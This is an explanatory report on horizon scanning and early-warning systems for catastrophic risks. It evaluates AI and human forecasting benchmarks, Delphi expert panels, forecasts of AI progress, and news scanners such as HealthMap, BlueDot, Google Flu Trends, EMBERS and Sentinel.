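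Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are good. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although they normally discuss and update forecasts in teams. Questions such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup are also unlike questions about new risks.

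A comparison with current human forecasts meets the first objection. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals at the forecasting platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin also well within chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Metaculus's 95% interval for the spring result ran from a human lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points. A scanner's designers would therefore need to choose their forecasting system carefully.

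Good Judgment also objects that, on market questions, ForecastBench shows the systems the current market price, which they can copy. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. This objection matters more for horizon scanning, because a danger that nobody has noticed has no market price. Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters on the benchmark in August, including the human ones. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the price they were given, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests.

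Even so, language models can now probably replace expert forecasters on many well-defined questions at a fraction of the cost. An analyst who found the students' preprint could ask a model how likely another group is to reproduce the result within six months and get a useful answer in minutes, but only after recognizing that the preprint was worth asking about.

A good Brier score also does not guarantee that the probabilities are accurate enough to act on, as *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* warns. In the earlier cost-loss example, a government should restrict access to an AI service if the risk exceeds 1.7%. Forecasts of 1% and 3% would lead to opposite decisions, but if the event did not happen, their Brier scores would differ by only 0.0008.

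The government would also want to know how much a restriction would reduce the risk. That requires a conditional forecast, which states how likely an event is if something else happens first. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that a new test is under way.

AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year, though some experts doubt that this shows a special problem. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open math problems) by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Over 1,000 questions, that miss would add only 0.0009 to the average Brier score. A system could therefore match the superforecasters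 on ForecastBench and still miss a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

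## Expert panels checked against what happened

Expert panels can spot developments with no market price and hardly any papers, because their members hear about unpublished work and can judge where it might lead. They can also find issues that do not yet have an established keyword, as *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* notes. Some panels have run long enough for researchers to compare their lists with what followed. The most careful checks come from conservation and health care. Few checks cover catastrophic technology, and those on AI mostly concern forecasts of test scores.

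### How a Delphi-style panel works

The annual conservation scan grew out of conservationists' failure to anticipate the environmental costs of biofuels. In 2006 President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels, and the European Union adopted similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the environmental costs, which became apparent only much later. In *Conservation issues on the horizon*, Sutherland and Ockendon write that conservationists might have foreseen the problem if they had been looking.

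In a Delphi-style panel, experts submit and score issues anonymously, discuss them, and score them again. Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues, in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, describe how theirs worked:

1. **Submission.** Each of the 26 panellists put forward two to five little-known issues that might affect wildlife within five to ten years. Between them they consulted about 700 people and came up with 96 issues. The organisers removed six on current funding politics and merged duplicates, which left 88.
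2. **Anonymous scoring.** Each panellist privately scored every issue from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and potential impact. Panellists received the issues in one of three different orders, so that fatigue would not always affect the same ones.
3. **Cross-examination.** The organisers took 35 issues forward and gave each panellist four or five that somebody else had submitted. The investigators are usually not specialists in the subject. Wintle and colleagues explain that outsiders should have fewer preconceptions, and that the specialists will contribute what they know anyway.
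4. **Workshop.** In September 2025 the panel discussed the 35 issues one by one, with 23 members in the room and three online.
5. **Rescoring.** Panellists privately scored each issue again after its discussion. The 15 issues with the highest median ranks made the final list.

The procedure gives novelty a lot of weight. The organisers treated an issue as too well known if more than 55% of the panel had heard of it, although panellists could argue for keeping it. Wintle and colleagues found that participants otherwise drift towards important issues that everybody already knows. The rule suits exploratory scanning, but it would remove most of the AI dangers that worry governments, because people have already heard of them.

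Discussion changes the results a great deal. Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020) ran a similar exercise on biotechnology, *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, and found that 11 of the final 20 issues had ranked outside the top 20 before the workshop, including four of the eventual top five. They take this as a sign that deliberation worked, but nobody has checked whether the issues that rose in discussion came true more often than the ones they displaced.

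Individual panellists agree surprisingly little. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) reports a median correlation of only 0.11 between the first-round rankings of each pair of participants in an earlier biotechnology panel. Averaging their scores makes the results more repeatable. For 21 people who agree this weakly, the standard formula for the reliability of averages predicts that average scores from a second panel drawn from the same pool would correlate at about 0.7 with those from the first. The top of the list is therefore fairly repeatable, but luck partly decides which issues narrowly make it.

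A panel is cheap but slow. Sutherland and Ockendon put the conservation scan's budget at £9,000 a year. The workshop for the 2026 scan took place in September, and the scan appeared in print the following January. If a panellist had found the students' preprint on replay schedules soon after they posted it in January, the panel would have discussed it in September, three months after a company put the method into a new model. The panel's list would have come out two months after the press noticed.

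While preparing the 2026 workshop, the organisers discovered that generative AI had helped to write two of the submitted issues. They examined both more strictly than the others, and neither reached the final 15. Two cases are too few to show whether AI suggests good issues.

### The 2009 list ten years later

The first conservation scan, in 2009, listed 15 issues. Ten years later, the organisers reviewed the research on each issue, counted how often scientific papers and news stories had mentioned it before and after 2009, and scored how much its importance had changed. According to their review, *Ten Years On*, five issues had come to have widespread effects. These included microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to collect environmental data. Six others had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

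If only the first five issues count as real signals, the panel's precision was 33%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 62%. If the six moderate issues also count, precision was 73%. Sutherland and Ockendon's summary, that almost all the issues have grown in importance, is more generous than either figure. The organisers were assessing their own work, though the counts of papers and news stories limited how lenient they could be.

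Kemp and colleagues estimate that the conservation scans identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public took notice. The panel was also ahead of much of its own profession. Wintle and colleagues describe a 2010 survey of conservation organisations in which 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics as an issue and 54% had not heard of synthetic (cultivated) meat.

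These results don't give the panel's recall. Calculating it would require a list of all the issues that became important to conservation between 2009 and 2019, compiled without reference to the panel's choices. Five hits would mean a recall of 50% if the list had ten issues, but only 10% if it had 50. Wintle and colleagues accept that research on missed issues is still needed.

The organisers could fill part of this gap with little effort. They have first-round scores for 88 issues from the 2026 scan, more than 70 of which did not make the list. If they checked all 88 in 2036, they would learn whether the chosen issues grew more often than the rejected ones, which the review of the 2009 list could not show. The check would still miss any issue that no panellist or contact had suggested, as happened with biofuels.

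It can also be hard to decide what counts as a hit. Sutherland and colleagues report that artificial superintelligence, an issue on the 2016 list, has developed rapidly, but their evidence mostly concerns ordinary AI tools for tasks such as identifying species and analysing sound recordings. The panel deserves some credit for raising AI a decade ahead, but readers could not have learned from the entry when or how fast AI would advance.

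Another issue from 2016 was unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. An international agreement that took effect in 2021 prevents it for at least 16 years. A scorer who looked only for damage would record a false alarm, although the danger may well have been real until governments acted. Sutherland and colleagues say nobody can determine whether a scan influenced what later happened to an issue.

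### A warning service scored like a medical test

Health services need definite predictions because they have to decide which new drugs and devices to prepare for. *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) treated the predictions of Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre like the results of a diagnostic test. A prediction that a technology would have an impact counted as a positive result, and three to five years later experts judged whether the predicted impact had occurred.

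| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 71% | 36–92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64–80% |
| Precision | 14% | 6–30% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged technologies that had no such impact) | 98% | 92–99% |

The precision is low because few technologies had an impact. Together, the figures imply a base rate of about 6%, or six technologies in every 100. The centre would flag about four of those six and about 25 of the other 94, so only four of its 29 flags (14%) would be right. The negative predictive value is less impressive than it looks for the same reason, since somebody who dismissed all 100 technologies would be right about 94 of them.

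The recall figure probably rests on very few cases. An interval from 36% to 92% is what five hits out of seven would produce.

The centre was about 2.6 times as likely to flag a technology that mattered as one that did not. This likelihood ratio is near the bottom of the range for the American court tools that Pollanen studied. It also gives reason to doubt the invented accuracy figures for the human analyst in the earlier example of a scanner with 520,000 items a year. An analyst with the British centre's recall and specificity would let through about 140 false alarms a year instead of 10, and precision after review would be 0.4% instead of 6.5%. The comparison is harsh, because predicting a technology's impact years ahead is harder than spotting a mistaken flag, but the centre's figures were at least measured.

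Simpson and colleagues caution that early-warning systems exist mainly to help health services control how new technologies spread, so a warning may reduce a technology's impact. A correct prediction would then look like a false alarm, and the true precision would be higher than 14%. They also caution that expert opinion is an imperfect standard, and its errors may bias all four figures. They still consider the accuracy acceptable. That is reasonable for a health service, which can read up on seven technologies to prepare for one.

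Later checks in health care have measured less. *RedETS Horizon Scanning*, by Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, examined a Spanish programme that identified 338 emerging technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% of the technologies had received a full official assessment, each three years after the scan found it. That is a useful lead time, but an assessment doesn't show that a technology had an impact, and officials may have assessed some technologies because the scan had flagged them. Kemp and colleagues also cite a review of a long-term Delphi exercise in health care, which found 14 of 18 predictions accurate. Like the conservation review, it covers only the issues that the experts listed.

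### Panels on dangerous biology

The two bioengineering panels covered topics closer to catastrophic risk. In the first, 27 participants from Britain and the United States cut 70 issues to 34 and then to 20. In the second, 38 participants from six continents cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20.

Kemp and colleagues looked back at the 2017 list and found that several issues had advanced quickly. A Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, had announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes, and plants with more efficient photosynthesis had grown about 20% more in a field trial. They mention only issues that had advanced, so their account does not give a hit rate.

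One of these successes was badly wrong about timing. The 2017 panel listed "platform technologies", reusable systems for making vaccines and tests against many diseases, among the issues that would matter most in more than ten years. By May 2020 researchers were using such platforms to develop many of the candidate COVID-19 vaccines. The panel could hardly have known when a pandemic would begin, but a government that planned around that timescale would have been at least seven years late.

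The selection criteria kept some of the worst dangers off the final list. The 2017 panel left out extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent because the field already discussed them widely. It left out xenobiology, the design of organisms with a chemistry unlike that of natural life, as too improbable, difficult or distant. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that issues can be good subjects for a horizon scan because they are improbable and distant.

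As a remedy, the organisers of the second scan secretly asked two participants to act as devil's advocates by proposing more speculative issues with larger effects, and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. The first pair proposed nine issues, of which six reached the shortlist and four the final 20, far more than the average participant managed. So the panel was willing to take strange ideas seriously once somebody had the job of raising them. But on average, 68% of participants had already heard of these ideas, about the same as the 70% for all issues.

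Mirror life, a form of xenobiology, has since become a prominent concern. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all these molecules reversed. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, the idea at first met with great enthusiasm. In their book *Regenesis*, George Church and Ed Regis suggested that mirror organisms would be safe to work with because they would not interact with other life.

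In December 2024 a group of scientists published a warning in *Science* that reversed this argument. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the handedness of their molecules, so they might fail to stop a mirror bacterium, which would also have no natural predators. *Microbial Primer* explains that even a mirror bacterium without toxins could therefore be extremely dangerous to people, animals and plants, and that no laboratory can guarantee containment. The group thought somebody could create mirror life within 10 to 30 years, according to *Mirror life at the crossroads*, and argued that nobody should do so without evidence that dispels these concerns.

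Governments responded quickly. Britain's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on mirror life in January 2025, and the US Congressional Research Service published a briefing the same month. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* also lists a UNESCO report and international meetings in Paris and Manchester, and notes that Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September 2025. Scientists in Japan held a symposium on how to regulate the work.

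People who had studied one technology in depth raised the alarm about this danger before any standing panel did. Finding it depended on noticing that a supposed safety feature could be a hazard. The 2017 bioengineering panel had set xenobiology aside, and mirror biomolecules entered the conservation list only in the 2026 scan, about a year after the warning. Software that counted papers would probably have been no quicker, because the literature was small and most of the early discussion was favourable.

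It may never be possible to check whether the warning was right. The record of the British meeting states that many of the risks will remain unclear unless mirror life comes into being. If scientists follow the advice, nobody will find out whether they avoided a disaster. Sutherland and colleagues note that researchers have yet to build several working parts of a mirror cell. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that the debate has concentrated on the dangers at the expense of possible benefits. The episode does show that experts can get governments to pay attention to a danger at least ten years before they expect it to arrive.

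### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI are easier to score, because many predict results on a named benchmark by a fixed date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. The best AI system could then solve about 7% of them. The forecasters expected the best score to reach about 13% by June 2022. It reached 50%, which they had not expected until 2025. But they slightly overestimated progress in making image-recognition programs resistant to tampering.

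In a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* was published, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probabilities that participants had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
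|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Large language models produced all four results, so anyone who underestimated those models in 2022 was likely to get every question wrong. The four mistakes are therefore not independent, and the table is better evidence of one large error than of a lasting tendency to underestimate AI.

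The participants overestimated progress in green energy, so they were not simply cautious about new technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

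Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two very simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A scanner for sudden jumps cannot rely on either rule, since both assume that no jump will occur.

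The tournament results also gave no basis for deciding whose views on catastrophe to trust. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions was not consistently related to their views on the long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. Organizers therefore cannot yet expect better estimates of existential risk from choosing panel members by their forecasting record.

The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The 277 experts in that survey answered between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). AI solved one of these problems about a year after the survey.

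The experts were right to think the event more likely than not, but it happened much earlier than most of them would have expected. If the chance is the same every year, a 60% chance by 2040 implies about a 6% chance in the first year. Events with a 6% chance do happen, so this single result would mean little if the other forecasts had been wrong as often in the opposite direction.

The latest results show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In one question, respondents predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80% success at the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and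 the median member of the public 3.

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the measured figure had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase the median expert expected by the end of the year. The forecast question concerns the longest time any model achieves, so the answer cannot fall. The public's median forecast is already too low, and the experts' will be too if any later model adds 18 minutes.

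Panellists have also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040. On the scale they used, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average rose in nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Forecasters who make full use of the evidence should revise upwards about as often as downwards, so repeated upward revisions suggest the earlier forecasts were too low.

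Survey estimates of when AI will match people at most tasks have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* compares a median date of 2061 in a 2018 paper with 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether researchers moved their estimates because of progress in AI or because of an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years away.

The wording of questions also affects the answers. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median date is 2050, but that question asks when most panellists will agree that such AI exists, so the answers depend on what panellists expect others to think as well as on how they expect the technology to develop. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* needed a correction because of an error involving a similarly framed question.

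When scored forecasts of AI have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated progress. The evidence is strongest for mathematics and language benchmarks between 2021 and 2025. It is weaker for the newest panel, because nobody has yet scored its forecasts as a whole and surprising early results tend to attract the most attention. Using language models as forecasters does not solve the problem, since they have also underestimated AI. Adding a fixed correction to every forecast would produce false alarms if progress slowed.

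For a warning system, the spread of forecasts may be more useful than the median. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for AI benchmarks were low, but the top quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030. When a sizeable minority makes forecasts like these, a government could begin low-cost preparations without waiting for the median to move. Nobody has yet tested how many false alarms that would produce. The institute plans to identify which forecasters were most accurate on such questions and see what they believe about other questions.

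## News scanners for epidemics, unrest and global catastrophes

An expert panel takes months to agree on a list, while a news scanner can send an alert within hours. Several scanners have run for years on live data, so knowledge of later events can't leak into their results, as it does in many backtests. Epidemics and protests happen often enough to give a fair idea of how accurate the scanners for them are. Sentinel, the scanner whose targets come closest to a catastrophic misuse of AI, is much harder to judge because global catastrophes are so rare.

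### Wuhan, December 2019

On 29 December 2019 clinicians at a hospital in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases with an apparent link to a live-animal market, according to *SARS to novel coronavirus*. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* records that a local hospital sent a report to the city and provincial health departments the same day. Over the next two days, three services outside China raised the alarm.

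ProMED is an email service whose editors, mostly specialists in infectious disease, check and circulate outbreak reports. HealthMap, at Boston Children's Hospital, automatically collects online news and social media posts about disease. BlueDot, a Canadian company, analyzes GDELT's stream of world news with its own machine-learning software, and medical experts then review the results.

| Local date and time | Event |
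|---|---|
| 29 December, Wuhan | Health departments receive the hospital's report |
| 30 December, evening, New York | A ProMED editor reads an email about the cases |
| 30 December, 11.12 p.m., Boston | HealthMap sends an automated alert about unidentified pneumonia in Wuhan |
| 30 December, just before midnight, New York | ProMED publishes a longer report and asks readers for information |
| 31 December | BlueDot sends its alert, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learns of the cluster |
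| 5 January | The WHO publishes its first notice |
| 6 January | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) makes an announcement |
| 9 January | The WHO issues a statement about a new coronavirus |

HealthMap's software was the fastest of the three, but the Associated Press reported in February 2020 that the software had rated the alert's seriousness at only 3 out of 5 and that HealthMap's researchers took days to see its importance. Marjorie Pollack, the ProMED editor, had begun work about four hours before HealthMap's alert. A contact had sent Pollack a link to a Chinese forum post about a notice from Wuhan's health agency, and Pollack got colleagues to look for confirmation. Wintle and colleagues class both services as automated searches followed by manual analysis, but this ProMED alert started with a personal email.

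BlueDot advertises that it was six days ahead of the CDC and nine days ahead of the WHO, and GDELT Project's *BlueDot's Alerting System Sent One Of The Earliest Coronavirus Alerts* makes the same comparison. Both figures measure the time to a public announcement, and the nine-day figure leaves out the WHO's notice of 5 January. Officials knew much sooner. According to a Reuters chronology that the GDELT Project quotes, a member of the US National Security Council received an email on the morning of 31 December that a health attaché in Beijing had sent the night before. When HealthMap sent its alert, it was already past noon on 31 December in Wuhan, which is 13 hours ahead of Boston. The scanners were therefore no earlier than the American government's channels and two days behind the local authorities.

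A few days' notice was still useful to a hospital or a small country with no attaché in Beijing. BlueDot also forecast where the disease would go next, which the first official notices did not. The company says it published a paper in January 2020 that identified eight of the top ten cities that would import the virus.

*Using Open-Source Intelligence to Detect Early Signals of COVID-19 in China* describes a search of the records of EPIWATCH, an Australian system that monitors open sources for outbreaks. The search found 11 reports of pneumonia cases in China between October and December 2019, compared with 12 in the same months of 2018, so software that watched for a rise in the number of reports would have flagged nothing. However, one report from November described a serious pneumonia of unknown cause in Hubei, the province that contains Wuhan. Another appeared on 26 December under the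 heading "One sample is suspected as novel coronavirus", but its link no longer works and the publisher seems to have withdrawn it. An analyst who saw that heading on the day and believed it would have been about five days ahead of HealthMap.

A report is easier to believe if somebody on the spot can check it. *Using EpiCore to Enable Rapid Verification of Potential Health Threats* describes a network of health workers who answer requests for such checks. In October 2020 local media in South Sudan reported three sudden deaths with bleeding, which raised fears of Ebola. Members of the network confirmed the deaths, but also reported that three more patients with similar symptoms had tested negative for Ebola and other haemorrhagic fevers, which calmed the fears. A scanner with many false alarms needs a second test like this one, of a different kind from the first. AI has no comparable network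 of people inside companies who could answer an analyst's questions about a rumour.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, which Google launched in November 2008, used searches instead of news. The CDC publishes the share of visits to doctors that are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google's engineers reasoned that people with flu would search for their symptoms straight away. Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues explained the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (2009):

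1. Count how often people in the United States entered each of the 50 million most common search queries, week by week.
2. Test how closely each query, taken alone, tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions.
3. Add up the best-matching queries, starting from the top, until adding more stops improving the match. This left 45 queries.
4. Fit a line that converts the share of searches, Q, into the share of visits to doctors, P:

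logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(Q) + error

Here logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x), which keeps the estimated share between 0 and 1. For later weeks that the engineers had not used for fitting, the estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures and were available after about a day.

The program had passed a better test than most text-mining backtests, yet in spring 2009 it badly underestimated the first wave of swine flu, the only flu pandemic of its lifetime. Steps 2 and 3 are the likely cause. When 50 million queries are compared with only 1,152 data points, many will fit for reasons unconnected with flu. "High school basketball" fitted well because the basketball season coincides with the flu season, and the engineers had to exclude it by hand. A program built this way partly detects winter, but swine flu arrived in spring, when people also used different search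 terms. Google revised the model that September.

Later, Google Flu Trends overestimated flu instead. In *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues found that its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Heavy press coverage of flu probably led healthy people to search for it. Google had also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and to list possible diagnoses when someone typed in a symptom. Both changes produced more flu searches without an increase in flu cases.

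Lazer and colleagues also compared Google Flu Trends with a simple projection from the CDC's own out-of-date figures. The average error was 0.486 for Google Flu Trends, 0.311 for the projection and 0.232 for a combination of the two. The searches therefore contained useful information, but only if forecasters kept correcting them against the official figures. Google revised the model again in 2013 and stopped publishing estimates in August 2015. That year Yang, Santillana and Kou presented a successor, ARGO, which combines searches with recent CDC reports and recalculates the weight of each query every week, so queries that stop tracking flu soon lose influence.

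All of these repairs relied on a steady supply of official figures to reveal the errors. Even so, the overestimates lasted about two years. A scanner for AI catastrophes that counted posts or articles expressing worry would have the same weakness, since a popular film about rogue AI could double the count. It would also have no weekly official figures to reveal the mistake.

### EMBERS and protests in Latin America

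IARPA, the agency behind FUSE, also ran Open Source Indicators, a programme that paid teams to forecast events such as protests, elections and disease outbreaks from public data. Its best-known product is EMBERS, described in *'Beating the News' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan et al., 2014). A team led by Virginia Tech began running the system in November 2012, and it covered ten Latin American countries. It collected tweets, news, blogs, food prices, exchange rates and other data around the clock, and sent out warnings without human approval.

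Several models ran in parallel. One searched for announcements of protests and converted phrases such as "march next Tuesday" into forecasts for specific dates. Another tracked the spread of calls to protest across Twitter, and a third looked for combinations of keywords and economic data that had preceded earlier unrest. A separate program merged their output and selected which warnings to send.

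Each warning had to state when and where the protest would happen, who would take part and why, and how probable it was. An invented example is a 70% probability that teachers will protest over pay in Oaxaca, Mexico, on 14 May. This is far more specific than an alert that unrest is rising in Mexico, so it is easier to tell if it was wrong.

Independent analysts at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, evaluated EMBERS's warnings. They read the region's newspapers and compiled a list of the protests that had occurred. They then paired each warning with at most one protest, so that several similar warnings could not all be counted as correct because of a single march. Each pair scored up to four points, one each for the date, the place, the group and the reason. The date score fell with each day of error and reached zero at seven days. If the teachers in the example marched in Oaxaca over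 pay on 16 May, the warning would score 5/7 of a point for the date and full marks for the rest, or 3.7 in total.

EMBERS averaged about 3.1 on this scale, with recall of roughly 80%, precision of roughly 70% and an average lead time of about nine days. No other scanner for social or political events has comparable results from live, independently scored forecasts. EMBERS's results are also much better than any that text mining achieved on emerging research.

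The results also need some discounting. MITRE measured lead time up to the first newspaper report of an event, which can come after the event itself. Many protests are easier to forecast than a biological attack, because organisers announce them in advance to get people to come. Protests are also so common in the region that a forecaster who predicted one in Mexico City every week would usually be right about the city and the week. None of the four points depends on the size of the event, so a march by 200 teachers counts as much as the start of a national uprising, even though only the uprising would surprise a government.

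Because protests are common, though, developers can measure a system's performance fairly precisely. If it catches 800 of 1,000 protests, the 95% interval for its recall runs from about 77% to 82%. Developers can compare countries, find one where a model does badly, and correct the model within weeks. A scanner for catastrophes might encounter only one real case in its lifetime, so its recall would be either 0% or 100%. If it missed that case, its developers could not tell whether the cause was a bad model or bad luck, and they would have no second case on which to test a correction.

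### How Sentinel works

Sentinel is a small non-profit organisation that grew out of a plan for an emergency response team for global catastrophes. Its software looks for events that could kill more than a million people, and for precursors of such events, according to NunoSempere, in *Eye of Sauron*, the guide to the code. It follows the pipeline of collecting, filtering, grouping and review, with people at the end:

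1. **Collection.** The main sources are Google News, GDELT, a Chinese military news site and Wikipedia's page of current events. The software also takes in CNN, the technology forum Hacker News, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's list of presidential actions. Separate tools cover Twitter and Reddit. Sentinel puts the total at millions of news items a week.
2. **Filtering.** Language models discard what looks unimportant.
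3. **Clustering.** The software groups the surviving articles by subject.
4. **Manual sorting.** A person goes through the list in a plain text window, opens or saves what matters and marks the rest as done, a cluster or a whole page at a time. Filtering by keyword helps to clear the duplicates that the clustering missed.
5. **Forecasting.** A handful of forecasters with strong records discuss the items and put probabilities on what might follow.
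6. **Publication.** The results go into a weekly brief, whose title carries a coloured symbol for the overall level of alarm.

*Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025), a fundraising post by cofounders Rai Sur and Nuño Sempere, sets out the organisation's finances. It was spending about $300,000 a year and had raised $700,000 towards a budget of about $1.6 million. Five part-time forecasters cost about $85,000 a year, and language model fees were around $500 a month. If the software processes two million items a week, those fees come to less than a hundredth of a cent per item. Most items can therefore get only a very cheap check, and detection depends on whether a dangerous item stands out at that stage.

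Wider coverage is expensive. The cofounders want to follow about 100,000 Reddit forums for early signs of AI incidents, new diseases and unrest, and a shallow reading costs about 50 cents per forum. Reading every forum once would therefore cost about $50,000, their entire proposed budget for such fees. They have found that a cheap model can filter the posts first, so that an expensive one reads only the promising ones.

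Sentinel's forecasters can differ widely in their estimates. *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026) put the chance that President Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before March at 30%, but individual estimates ranged from 5% to 65%. Sentinel explained to a reader that the headline figure is the geometric mean of the individual estimates.

A geometric mean multiplies the estimates together and takes the root, which pulls the result towards the low ones. If three forecasters put a danger at 1% and a fourth at 20%, the geometric mean is 2.1%, while the ordinary average is 5.8%. This limits the effect of one forecaster who overestimates a danger, but it also reduces the influence of one who has noticed something the others missed. In April 2026 the team considered whether a change in how states award their votes in presidential elections would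 make an American civil war by 2030 more likely. Sempere (2026) reported in *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* that one forecaster's estimate jumped from 2.5% to 7%, and the published figure moved from 1.6% to 2%. Sentinel also prints the range of estimates, which is a sensible precaution.

The colours are less useful. The January brief was green, although it gave a 66% chance of an American strike on Iran before April and a 17% chance of regime change there. When a reader asked about a later yellow code, Sentinel conceded that the codes were "a bit undefined". A government that wanted to match its response to the size of a risk would have to use the probabilities instead.

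### What Sentinel's record can show

Sentinel has had some success in anticipating wars. In Nuño's *History and origins of the Sentinel project*, the founder recalls foreseeing Russia's invasion of Ukraine about two weeks ahead, before the organisation existed. Its team later had warning of Iranian strikes on Israel both a week and a day before they happened. The 66% forecast on Iran also looks good, since by April 2026 the United States was blockading Iranian ports and the Strait of Hormuz was largely closed. Sentinel also says it reported in October 2025 that Delcy Rodríguez, then Venezuela's vice-president, might be in secret contact with American officials. Some months later, the United States captured President Maduro and Rodríguez took over.

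The organisation itself chose to mention these cases, and other people were also watching armies and warships gather. The fairest summary of its accuracy is its Brier score, which rai and NunoSempere reported as 0.1777 in November 2025. They added that it was unclear what to compare this score with, because they do not select questions for difficulty.

Sentinel's score means little without that information, as two other published scores show. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, scored 0.217 on 743 predictions about its own work. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* gives the public forecasting site Metaculus an overall score of 0.126, but a reader who later tried to reproduce that figure got 0.092 from the site's own page. Sentinel's score falls between the foundation's and Metaculus's, but this is very weak evidence about skill because all three answered different questions.

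Even a perfect forecaster's score depends on how likely the events in the questions are. Someone who always states the true probability, p, will average p(1 − p) over many questions. That is about 0.177, almost exactly Sentinel's score, if every event has a 23% chance, and 0.029 if every event has a 3% chance. Sentinel could therefore improve its score a great deal by asking more questions about unlikely disasters and giving each one a probability near zero.

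There is little later record of how accurate Sentinel's forecasts have been. When readers asked in 2026 for regular figures on calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), Sentinel pointed them to a separate note by Sempere and said it could mention it in the next newsletter. The most important forecasts will take longer to check. In April 2026 the team gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or campaign would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year, and a 1.6% chance that one would be followed within ten trading days by a fall of at least 27% in the main American share index. For the first estimate, the forecasters cited three computer worms of the early 2000s that they thought had caused that much damage. The second has no similar precedent, and if nothing happens by April 2027, that result will be consistent with a estimate of 0.1% or 5% as well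 as 1.6%.

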